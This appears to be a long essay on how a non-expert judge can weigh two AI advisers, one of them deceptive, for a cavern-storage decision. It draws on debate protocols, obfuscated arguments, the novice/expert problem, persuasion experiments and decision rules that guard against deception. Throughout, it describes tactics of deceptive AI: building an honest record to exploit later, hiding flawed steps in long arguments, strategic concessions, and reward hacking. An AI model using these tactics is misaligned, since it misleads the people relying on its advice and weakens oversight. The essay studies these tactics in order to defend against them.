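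The prover gains the difference between the estimator's probability and the truth if it bets in the right direction, and loses that difference otherwise. Until the last round, the estimator's next statement is used in place of the truth. Suppose the estimator gives a subclaim a 90% chance of being true, then assigns probabilities to its parts that together imply 60%. A prover that bet "too high" gains 0.3. Later rounds have larger stakes, so an honest prover that eventually shows that the estimator is wrong wins back more than it lost earlier. The prover also receives a starting reward, which increases with the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer.

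In the 1,000-step example, treated as if the prover had set out every step in one round, the estimator knows that exactly one step is false but not which. It can give each step a 99.9% probability of being true and the whole argument a probability of zero, because it is allowed to say how the steps depend on each other. The prover has to bet against one of these numbers. If it picks a step at random and bets that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. The obfuscated argument therefore gains it nothing on average, because the prover doesn't know which step is false either.

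In practice, each round must have only a few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With two subclaims the factor is 64, and with ten it is about a billion.

The paper proves that an honest prover has a strategy that secures a positive reward against any estimator, if the prover can answer every subclaim itself and its argument is stable, in a sense explained below. It also proves that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward using only moderately more computation than the prover does. This second result doesn't require stability, so obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest prover. If the prover must commit to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, provers do best by answering nearly all questions correctly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun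 found an error in the definition of stability in the 2025 version of the main theorem and corrected it for the July 2026 version.

These results are about training, and they help the official only indirectly. They concern averages over many questions, and the reward in any one debate is an imperfect sign of who was right. They also show that a good estimator exists but not how to find it, because the proof uses the true answers to construct it. If someone had successfully trained her advisers this way, she would have a reason to expect honest answers. Running the same game once on Friday would tell her much less. The later rules by Li and colleagues are stronger in this respect, because their guarantee applies to each question.

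### What stability demands

An argument is stable with factor ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors coincide. When ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion.

In the example where two thirds of the published papers support a method, ρ is 4. It is also 4 for a chain of four steps that must all hold. For the chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% doubt about each step is compatible with one of them always being false. Arranging the chain as ten rounds of two does not help, because each round has a ρ of 2 and these multiply to 1,024. Training needs about that many debates to distinguish an honest prover from a liar.

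An honest prover loses if the only arguments for a true answer are unstable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accepts this limitation for the sake of safety, since the rules provide no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. However, the prover needs to find only one stable argument.

The assumption is most plausible where a conclusion rests on many separate pieces of uncertain evidence, as it often does in medicine or in court. Suppose the truthful adviser shows the official that 30 of 40 comparable caverns cracked, and the official would treat a bare majority as decisive. Ten of those 30 reports would have to be wrong to change the verdict, so ρ is only 3. But the whole argument depends on the claim that the 40 caverns are comparable to hers. If that claim is as doubtful as the individual reports and nothing else supports it, the argument is less stable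 than it appears from the count.

Mathematical proofs usually fail the test, and so do accounts that must add up exactly and long simulations in which one wrong step spoils the result. The paper suggests that advisers could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and debate only the rest. This depends on what the paper calls an optimistic hope that all relevant questions divide neatly into precise ones and ones with plenty of overlapping evidence. The official's question probably doesn't fit this division, because working out how the salt flows takes both measurement and long calculation, and an error in either could lead to the roof cracking.

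### How common are such arguments?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for making debate a basis for training very capable systems safely. The urgency of finding a solution depends on how often such arguments would arise, and there is little evidence about that.

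The reading-comprehension experiments of Michael and colleagues could hardly have revealed the problem, though they are sometimes taken as reassuring. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when their judges heard a single human consultant, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the story can correct this by quoting the missing passage. A question about a short story also rarely needs an argument so long that neither debater could find a mistake in it.

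In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suspected that obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances, because the liar has to spread the chance of error over many claims without contradicting itself. Someone replied that mild cases are probably common, arising, for example, whenever someone asks for the best of something and more work might turn up a better answer, but that an opponent with more computing time could win most of them. The reply described the prime-number example as much worse because there is no partial progress between knowing nothing and finding a factor.

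When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the new rules from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to other researchers, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. In her view, the rules do not solve the examples from 2020. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, objected that obfuscation can now make true arguments lose but can no longer make false ones win. Barnes answered that this had always been the problem, since a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. I think Barnes has the stronger argument in the official's case, because the official has to choose by Friday and ignoring both reports would leave her no better off than tossing a coin.

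Barnes also allowed that the problem might be rare. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that better experiments were needed, and said that those done since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who study each case closely, and would ask whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau proposed questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible only to the debaters. A liar could then present a different but valid proof, and the honest debater would have to appeal to what mathematicians find natural.

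A first attempt to train language models with the new rules has since failed, though for reasons that have little to do with obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) asked small models of one to eight billion parameters about passages of several thousand words. Larger models stood in for the human judge. In the smallest version, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour during training. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

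Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, rather than to the models' size, but their results do not establish this. They list the small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations, and they did not measure obfuscation. If a prover cannot break a claim into relevant parts, it cannot hide an error among them.

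*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports somewhat more encouraging results. As a single model was trained to please an AI judge on mathematics problems, the judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. Training with debate mitigated this problem. If obfuscated arguments were an easy way to win, we might expect the debaters to have found them and accuracy to have fallen there too. But the problems had known answers, and many may have had solutions short enough for an opponent to check in full.

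## The view that the judge should assess the advisers, not the arguments

If nobody can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the official gains little by reading it again. She can still ask which adviser deserves to be believed. This is the question Goldman asked about human experts. His novice has no opinion on the subject that she would rely on, and she cannot become an expert before she has to decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind. Goldman thought a novice could sometimes have good reasons for it, and he listed five possible sources of evidence:

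- the arguments, as far as the novice can judge them
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", who assess other experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman was thinking of people, who are often mistaken or biased but only sometimes lie. The official's deceptive adviser can prepare for every item on the list.

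### Winning the exchange

An argument can justify a belief directly if the novice has good reason to accept its premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This is rarely possible when only experts can assess the premises. Goldman suggests that the novice can also learn something indirectly from how the experts perform. Suppose the adviser who recommends refusal answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several of the first adviser's points unanswered. The official cannot tell whether the answers are true, but the best explanation may be that the first adviser knows more, which would make it more likely to be right.

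This inference works only if the winner owes its success to knowledge rather than debating skill. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time unless the experts also debate well. The inference also requires the more knowledgeable adviser to say what it believes. A deceptive adviser may know more about salt than its opponent and use that knowledge to defend the wrong answer. In any case, both of the official's advisers have replied to everything, so neither has won in Goldman's sense.

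When an adviser gives up its case, that is strong evidence that its answer is false. In a study by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers abandoned the answer they had been told to defend in 8% of the conversations where it was false, but in only one of the 1,467 where it was true, a difference of more than a hundredfold. However, a single puzzle about sourdough accounted for almost half the cases in which an adviser gave up, and this sign seems to be disappearing. The newer of the two models, GPT-5, never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions on which advisers gave up most often before they tested GPT-5, but on the remaining questions the older model, GPT-4.5, had still abandoned 4.6% of its false answers.

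### Conceding points to look honest

The official might put more trust in an adviser that admits weaknesses in its own case. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) uses game theory to show why a persuader would make such admissions. In the model, an expert knows all the arguments for and against an option, and the option's quality is the proportion of those arguments that favour it. An honest expert reveals them all, while a persuader wants the option chosen whatever its merits. Neither can invent or misdescribe an argument, but the persuader can leave some out, and the judge does not know how many there are.

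Suppose a persuader wants the cavern approved and knows six arguments for it and ten against. If it reported all six and none against, the official would be suspicious, because an honest expert would rarely find nothing against a plan, so it also reports a few arguments against. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the persuader reveals every argument for the cavern and some against, up to a limit.

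If the limit is four, the official rates the plan's quality at 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%, whether she hears no arguments against it or four. The true quality in this example is 6 / 16, or 37.5%. (The whole numbers are for illustration, since the model uses continuous quantities.) Fewer concessions suggest a better plan if the adviser is honest, but more hidden arguments if it is a persuader, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel out.

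A fifth concession would prove the adviser honest, because no persuader concedes that much. But it would also lower the official's estimate to 6/11, or 55%. A concession is therefore evidence of honesty only if it weakens the adviser's case more than a persuader would accept. Dziuda also finds that a persuader exaggerates more when the judge expects honesty, so a vendor's good reputation makes this problem worse.

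The model has only one expert. Dziuda notes that in earlier work by the economists Milgrom and Roberts, two experts with opposite interests together reveal everything. This would help the official if she could recognise a genuine argument, as both models assume. But she cannot tell a real objection about salt from an invented one, so a deceptive adviser can also concede points that are trivial or made up.

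Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers defending a false answer were more likely to acknowledge the other person's view, with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but".

### Going by the numbers

Suppose the official consults ten more advisers and nine recommend approval. Goldman argues that the number who agree may add no evidence. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

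If the guru is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and moves the official from 50% to 70%. If a second person who is equally reliable reaches the same opinion independently, the ratio rises to 5.4 and her confidence to 84%. A follower would have agreed with the guru whether he was right or wrong, so a follower's agreement leaves her at 70%. So would the agreement of a thousand followers. Goldman's general formula is:

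ratio for both opinions = ratio for the first × (chance that the second agrees if the first is right / chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong)

The second person can add nothing even if he doesn't follow the guru slavishly. If he adopts 40% of the guru's opinions, but is no more likely to adopt the correct ones than the wrong ones, the fraction in brackets is still 1. He adds something only if he would have caught some of the guru's errors, either by investigating separately or by testing the guru's reasons. When experts are divided, a few independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger group who copy each other. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

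Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers, or siding with the view that more experts hold, is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can add something even when they are not independent. He objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. Coady identifies what is true in Goldman's principle by drawing on economic research into information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. He ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

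Even a mere follower can be informative. Suppose half of all salt experts are right 90% of the time and the other half are guessing. The mayor knows nothing about salt, but he has heard gossip about the experts, and he adopts the views of 80% of the good ones and 40% of the guessers. When an expert the official has never heard of recommends approval, the official's confidence that approval is right rises from 50% to 70%. She then learns that the mayor follows this expert, and her confidence rises to about 77%. The mayor has only repeated what the expert said, but his choice of expert is evidence that the expert is good. Goldman's formula still gives the right answer here, because the mayor is more likely to agree when the expert is right. The example shows only that someone can copy an opinion without being the kind of follower Goldman describes.

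Copies of one AI model are much closer to the guru's followers. If ten copies read the same survey and agree, the official can be more confident that none of them made a random slip. But all ten will share any mistake or hidden aim that comes from the model's training. The copies also did not choose their opinion by looking for a reliable expert, as the mayor did. Advisers from different companies would be better, although they have probably learned from many of the same texts. (Goldman makes a similar point about human experts in one field, who have often been influenced by the same third person.) The official would learn most from an adviser that received the raw survey data without seeing either report.

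Levy doubts that novices can judge whether experts are independent enough of one another. Scientists have to rely on each other, and how much they should varies by field. A layperson would need to know a lot about climate science to assess climate sceptics' claim that the scientific consensus is groupthink.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, in which the people who award a degree confirm that the holder has mastered the methods and basic facts they consider essential. The equivalents for an AI adviser are its scores on standard tests and the reports of outside auditors. These mostly measure ability, and a deceptive adviser may be as able as a truthful one. An audit of honesty would be more useful, as long as the adviser could not tell when it was being tested.

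The official would also have to decide which auditors to trust, and Levy argues that this repeats the original problem. He adds that long-running disputes tend to have people with impressive credentials on both sides. Campaigns to cast doubt on mainstream science, for example, have enlisted a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

The advisers' interests look like a more promising basis for judging them. Goldman says that if only one of two experts has a reason to lie, and a novice knows nothing else about them, she should trust the other. He cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of this gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, but it is large enough that readers should consider who funded a report.

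A person's interests are often among the easier facts for a novice to discover. An AI adviser's interests are harder to discover, because its operator may have given it confidential instructions and its training may have given it an aim that nobody intended. The official can look up who sells each adviser, but that won't help her tell them apart if one company sold her both.

### Track records

Goldman thinks past performance may be the novice's best evidence. One objection is that someone who cannot assess an expert's present answer could not have assessed the earlier ones either. He replies that many claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a driver who cannot diagnose an engine can tell whether the repair worked. Success is most impressive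 when many answers were possible, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. Once a novice has identified a few real experts this way, she can also place some trust in the people they have trained or recommended.

The claim about the cavern roof cannot be checked for another ten to thirty years, so the official needs the advisers' track record on similar, shorter-term forecasts. Even then, people may dispute the results. Levy points out that researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the death rate, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count.

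The more serious problem is that a deceptive adviser can build a good record to exploit later, as a lying chess adviser did in one experiment. Suppose a truthful adviser gets 95% of yes-or-no questions right. It then has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row. An adviser that lies on about half of the questions at random has a chance of about one in a million, so a perfect record practically rules it out. But an adviser that answers honestly until a lie is worthwhile has the same 36% chance as the truthful one, so the record can't distinguish those two, however long it is. The record may also not apply to the current adviser, since a company can change the model or its instructions between questions.

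### How people respond to an AI adviser's record

The student experiment described earlier was the first of four that Jones and colleagues ran on how an adviser's record affects trust. Participants first answered thirty questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the adviser to be right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the last conversation, it always opposed the participant's own answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

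The table shows how often the adviser won the last conversation, meaning that the participant ended up choosing its answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the correct answers | After four right | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
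| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 students. The fourth used adults recruited online, 263 of whom acted as judges. In experiments 1 and 2, the last conversation was about a question the participant was unsure about. In experiment 3, it was about one the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the adviser always argued for a false answer. In the other three experiments, the adviser's last answer was true about half the time.

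When participants did not learn the correct answers, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Participants did have some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Across the first two experiments, in the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, it won 84% of its disagreements with participants when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. But students who resisted a false claim did not then distrust the adviser that had made it. A record seems to help people only if someone else tells them which answers were correct.

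When participants did learn the answers, they relied more on advisers that had been right, which was reasonable but made them easier to deceive. In experiment 1, an AI adviser that had been right four times won 96% of the final conversations in which it argued for a false answer, although there were only 24 of these. In experiment 3, two thirds of the students in this position gave up a correct answer they had been confident about. A deceptive adviser could deliberately build a record of correct answers and exploit it in the same way.

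Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human advisers. An AI adviser that had always been right won the last conversations 35 percentage points more often than one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the difference was only 6 points and was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers explained even correct answers badly and so got less credit for them. These advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so the result may not apply to human experts.

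It is less clear how much of the 35 points came from trust gained through right answers and how much from trust lost through wrong ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. AI advisers won 83% of the first conversations in which they disagreed with the participant, and the rise to 90% after a perfect record was not significant. But the advisers defended true answers more often in those first conversations than in the last ones. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations with an equal share of true answers, the advisers' success rate rose from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that a good record adds some trust.

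Experiment 4 also measured the advantage of arguing for the truth:

| Adviser | Won when its answer was true | Won when its answer was false | Advantage of truth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points | 1.2 |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points | 2.0 |

The human advantage was statistically significant, while the AI advantage narrowly missed significance. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. If these estimates are accurate, a judge who is 50% confident in an answer should become about 55% confident after being convinced by the AI, and about 66% confident after being convinced by a person. Human advisers did worst when defending a false answer they had themselves rejected, winning 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they had believed the false answer.

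Across all four experiments, the AI's advantage from being right was larger when the participant had been more confident in the opposing answer. It was about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and 17 points at 90%. The official has no confident opinion about salt, so she is probably near the 1-point end. Being confident would not protect her much either, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

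Each participant heard only one adviser, had no financial reason to be accurate and finished all five conversations in one sitting. An opposing adviser might have exposed some of the false claims.

### Should novices stop trying?

Levy does not deny that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant, but he argues that people can use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, and someone who trusts a sceptical think tank will trust the experts it promotes. Both check credentials, and the one who ends up trusting the wrong experts may have checked just as carefully. To check better, they would need expertise they lack. Levy compares them to scientists who judge disputes outside their own fields. If those scientists are unreliable, a layperson who tries to settle such a dispute is likely to be at least as unreliable.

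Levy's examples are mostly disputes that have lasted for years, such as the one over climate change. They make credentials and track records look less useful than they are, because a dispute that either could settle would usually have ended sooner. Levy says of track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". But the official's dispute is new, and perhaps nobody has yet looked up the advisers' earlier forecasts. However, a deceptive AI adviser may have prepared for that check, so Levy's pessimism is more justified here than it would be if the official were choosing between two ordinary contractors.

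Levy would rather change the environment than teach novices to choose better. When towns grew too large for buyers to know the sellers, people gradually came to rely partly on trade associations, stock exchanges and laws instead of personal reputation. He wants similar institutions to make the visible signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability. For AI advisers, this could mean inspectors who can read an adviser's confidential instructions, or a public record tied to one exact version of a model. The ministry would have needed these before it bought the advisers. If they do not exist by Friday, the official can still discount what both advisers tell her by a fixed rule, without deciding which is honest.

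## The view that the judge can decide well without knowing which adviser is honest

The official needs to make the right decision about the cavern, and finding the honest adviser is only one way to do that. In one chess experiment, a player won while trusting the wrong adviser. People who hold this view look for rules that give a judge a good result on average, or at least limit her losses, whichever adviser is lying.

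### Ten doors and one prize

The simplest such rule comes from *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020). A player may open one of N doors, one of which hides a prize. An adviser knows where the prize is but may want the player to lose. A player who guesses has a 1/N chance of winning. A player who follows the adviser wins whenever the adviser is friendly, so the player should follow it if the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors, the player should follow even an adviser that is 80% likely to be hostile, because this raises the chance of winning from 10% to 20%.

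This was a complication for Miller and colleagues, who wanted to train friendly and hostile chess advisers and study how a weaker player should handle their advice. They would learn little from situations in which the player should simply obey. She should also obey when she is almost certain to lose, because she then risks little by following suspicious advice. Miller and colleagues suggested a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise her final score, since bad advice could then always make her result worse.

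They also proposed giving the player a friendly and a hostile adviser at once, without telling her which is which. The doors can illustrate how much this might help, although the figures here are not from their paper. Suppose there are ten doors and exactly one of the two advisers is truthful. The deceptive adviser names a different door from the truthful one, since otherwise it would lead the player to the prize. Together the advisers rule out the other eight doors, so she can toss a coin between the two named doors and win half the time instead of a tenth of the time, even though she doesn't know which adviser is honest.

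Now suppose the prize is £100 and the deceptive adviser's door costs whoever opens it £60. Tossing the coin still earns her £20 on average. If that door costs £300, she loses £100 on average, and she should ignore both advisers and walk away. The two options are equally good when the loss equals the prize. (If she has to open a door and only one hides a loss, she should pick one of the eight that nobody named.)

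The official can only approve or refuse. One adviser recommends approval and the other refusal, so their disagreement rules out neither option. The ministry would learn more by asking the same advisers which of ten sites is the only safe one, because if they named different sites, it could rule out the other eight.

She can still take into account how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the possible results, in millions of pounds, are these:

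| Decision | If the cavern is sound | If the roof would crack | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the full plan | +100 | −400 | −150 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve a trial at low pressure | +30 | −10 | +10 |

At even odds, she should approve the trial, or refuse if a trial isn't an option. Approving the full plan is better than refusing only if she is more than 80% confident that the cavern is sound. This is a sensible way to decide, but if she thought the odds were even before the advisers wrote their reports, she would have made the same choice without them.

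### Believing an adviser up to a point

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a judge who consults one adviser and knows how likely it is to be truthful. A truthful adviser reports its real belief, such as a 70% chance that a patient is ill, while an untruthful one can report anything. They look for the decision rule that gives the judge the best average result if an untruthful adviser does as much damage as it can.

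The best rule uses what Dworczak and Smolin call a trust region, a range of reported beliefs that the judge takes at face value. If a report falls outside the range, she treats it as if it were at the nearest edge, which they call clipping. An adviser can therefore influence her, but only up to a limit she sets.

They work out the range for a doctor who is deciding whether to order more tests. An AI system reads the patient's X-ray and reports the probability of illness, and the doctor forms a separate opinion from an interview. Before either looks, illness and health are equally likely. Both mistakes are equally bad, and the doctor and the system are each as likely to arrive at any one probability as at any other. If a is the chance that the system is truthful, and a is above one half, the lower edge of the range is:

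(√((1 − a)(1 + 2a)) − (1 − a)) / 2a

The upper edge is 100% minus the lower one, which gives these ranges:

| Chance that the system is truthful | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the system is 75% likely to be truthful and reports a 95% chance of illness, while the doctor's own estimate is 30%. The doctor clips the report to 64%. Multiplying the odds gives about 1.77 × 0.43 = 0.76, or a 43% chance of illness, so the doctor orders no tests. Using the unclipped report would have given 89%. At this level of trust, even if the system reports a 100% chance, the doctor orders tests only if their own estimate is at least 36%.

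The upper edge is at 64% because that is the average chance of illness among patients given a high report, once the doctor allows for lies. Among 1,000 patients, the system is truthful about 750 and reports more than 64% for about 270 of them, whose real chance of illness averages 82%. It is untruthful about the other 250. For 125 of these, its own estimate is below 50%, so it does the most harm by reporting a high figure. Their real chance of illness averages 25%. Across all 395 high reports, the average chance of illness is 64%. A clever liar spreads its false reports so that the doctor has no more reason to believe a report of 99% than one of 70%.

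The official is in a weaker position than the doctor because she has no opinion of her own about salt. Dworczak and Smolin show that a judge with two options and no private information should, except in borderline cases, either follow the adviser completely or ignore it. Suppose she can only approve or refuse the full plan, and a single adviser knows whether the cavern is sound. If the adviser is truthful, following it earns her £50 million on average, because half of all such caverns are sound. If it is hostile, it will recommend approval exactly when the roof will crack, and following it costs her £200 million on average. Following it is better than refusing only if the adviser is more than 80% likely to be truthful.

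A judge can use less trustworthy advisers when a question has more possible answers. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the level of trust above which advice can be useful lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of possible states of the world. This threshold is 1/N in the doors example and always 1/2 for yes-or-no questions.

Their model has only one adviser, but a second would give the official no more information if exactly one adviser is truthful and both know the answer. The deceptive adviser would always recommend the opposite of what the truthful one recommends, so she could predict the second recommendation from the first. Each adviser is 50% likely to be truthful, well short of the 80% she needs. If a reliable audit raised that probability to 85% for the first adviser, she could follow its recommendation without reading the other report.

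A second adviser is more useful if both have to state probabilities. Suppose one gives the cavern a 70% chance of being sound and the other gives it 20%. One of these figures is honest, and both are below the 80% she needs, so she can refuse without knowing which to believe. But a deceptive adviser that knows her threshold will make sure the two figures fall on opposite sides of it.

This depends on knowing how likely an adviser is to be truthful. The official knows the probability only because she has been told that exactly one of the two is lying. A ministry that buys an AI system has no such guarantee, and if it overestimates the probability, its trust region will be too wide.

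### Advisers whose biases cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) do not assume that any adviser is truthful. They imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system aims both to help the patient recover and to get its sponsor's drug prescribed, so none has the same aims as the doctor. But if one company's sale is always another's loss, averaging the systems' aims cancels out their biases and leaves only the goal of improving the patient's health.

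The general condition is that the user's interests lie in the convex hull of the advisers' interests. This means that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, with no negative weights, matches the user's payoff to within a small error ε, apart from a constant, for every decision and every state of the world.

A courtroom example from the same paper shows how this can help. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same number of points as the judge if the judge convicts, and the defence attorney does if the judge acquits. The other lawyer gets nothing, so the two lawyers' points always add up to the judge's.

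Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the initial odds anyway. The defence attorney vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge then gives each of these defendants even odds of being guilty and, by assumption, acquits at even odds.

| | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
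| Each lawyer ignores the other | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The judge learns the truth | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The judge averages 1.67 points, the same as if she had convicted everybody without listening to either lawyer. But the prosecutor would double its own score by revealing who is guilty, and it has a reason to do so once it takes the defence attorney into account.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose the user is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, and one of her advisers starts behaving like a perfectly aligned one. Her payoff rises, and so does the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, because the two match. At least one adviser would therefore gain by making this change itself. In equilibrium no adviser can gain from such a change, so the user's payoff must already be within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, on a scale from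 0 to 1. This version of the proof assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to her best decision. The guarantee holds without that assumption if she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one.

An adviser that wants the exact opposite of what the user wants does not help the weighted average match her interests, because including it cancels some of the interest that the others share with her. If all her advisers are like this, no weighted average will match her interests. It is also not enough for advisers to want opposite verdicts. If one only wants the official to approve and the other only wants her to refuse, no average of their aims depends on whether the roof will crack. By contrast, the lawyers in the example each preferred a correct verdict to a wrong one in their own favour.

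The official's pair meets the condition, because one of her advisers shares her aims and can have all the weight. But this doesn't help her much, since Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each adviser behaves in every situation and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. Anyone who knew that much about the advisers would already know which one was lying.

The researchers tested whether the condition is realistic by asking a small OpenAI model to score 1,000 moral scenarios. Its scores under one instruction stood in for the user's opinions, and its scores under 100 rewordings stood in for the advisers'. The best weighted average of the advisers' scores had about 52% less error than the best single adviser, and about 71% less in a similar test against real people's film ratings. These simulated advisers were inaccurate without trying to deceive anyone, so the results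 support combining well-meant but flawed systems more than they support combining liars.

### Giving the adviser less to work with

A judge can also limit the damage before she asks for advice. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a decision maker who chooses which facts about patients an AI system may use when it recommends treatment. The system is either fully aligned with the decision maker or fully opposed to her. She gains 1 point for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 point for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 points for leaving a patient untreated.

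Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment, and the system may use one fact that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and the system reports this, so the decision maker treats that group and gains 0.4 points per patient overall. A hostile system could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie agrees with the known total. The decision maker would then treat the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and lose 0.6 points per patient overall.

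A less informative fact makes this kind of lie less harmful. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, and the system may use only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. It cannot claim that most of the 99% need treatment, because the known 25% rate rules that out. At worst, it can get the 1% treated unnecessarily. If half of all patients need treatment, this protection largely disappears, because a hostile system can then make a believable case for treating either group.

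When few patients need treatment, each extra patient the system can influence adds equally to the possible harm and the possible benefit. A decision maker who cares only about the average result should therefore give the system all the useful information if it is more likely to be aligned than not, and none otherwise. Withholding only some of the information makes sense for someone who must avoid the worst case. The official's advisers have already read the plan, but the ministry could apply the same idea by using their advice to decide what to do with one small cavern before deciding about the rest.

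*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports a similar limit on the kinds of problems people hand over. It proves that handing every decision to an AI whose values differ from a person's is rational only if the difference is very small. Handing over certain kinds of decisions can be rational even if the difference is moderate, provided the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the person or can do things the person cannot.

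### Leaders and their experts

Governments have long relied on experts whose work their leaders cannot check. A general may exaggerate a military threat, and an engineer may favour projects he knows how to build. Leaders manage because they know roughly how each adviser is biased, can ask somebody else and keep the final decision. If AI advisers are like this, the official is in an uncomfortable position that leaders have faced before.

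*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased expert, or both. Consulting both is best when neither is very biased. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may do better to consult only the expert, because the expert is more truthful when consulted alone. If the bias grows further, she should consult only the loyal adviser.

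A numerical example helps explain the first reversal. Suppose the official is choosing a storage pressure on a scale from 0 to 1. She has one test result and the expert has another. The expert wants the pressure to be 0.11 higher than the evidence supports. If he is her only adviser, his report moves her decision by 0.25. When his result is unfavourable, telling the truth leaves the pressure 0.11 below what he wants, and lying pushes it 0.14 above, so he tells the truth. If she also consults somebody who knows nearly as much, his report moves her decision by about 0.20. Lying now leaves the pressure 0.09 above what he wants, so he lies.

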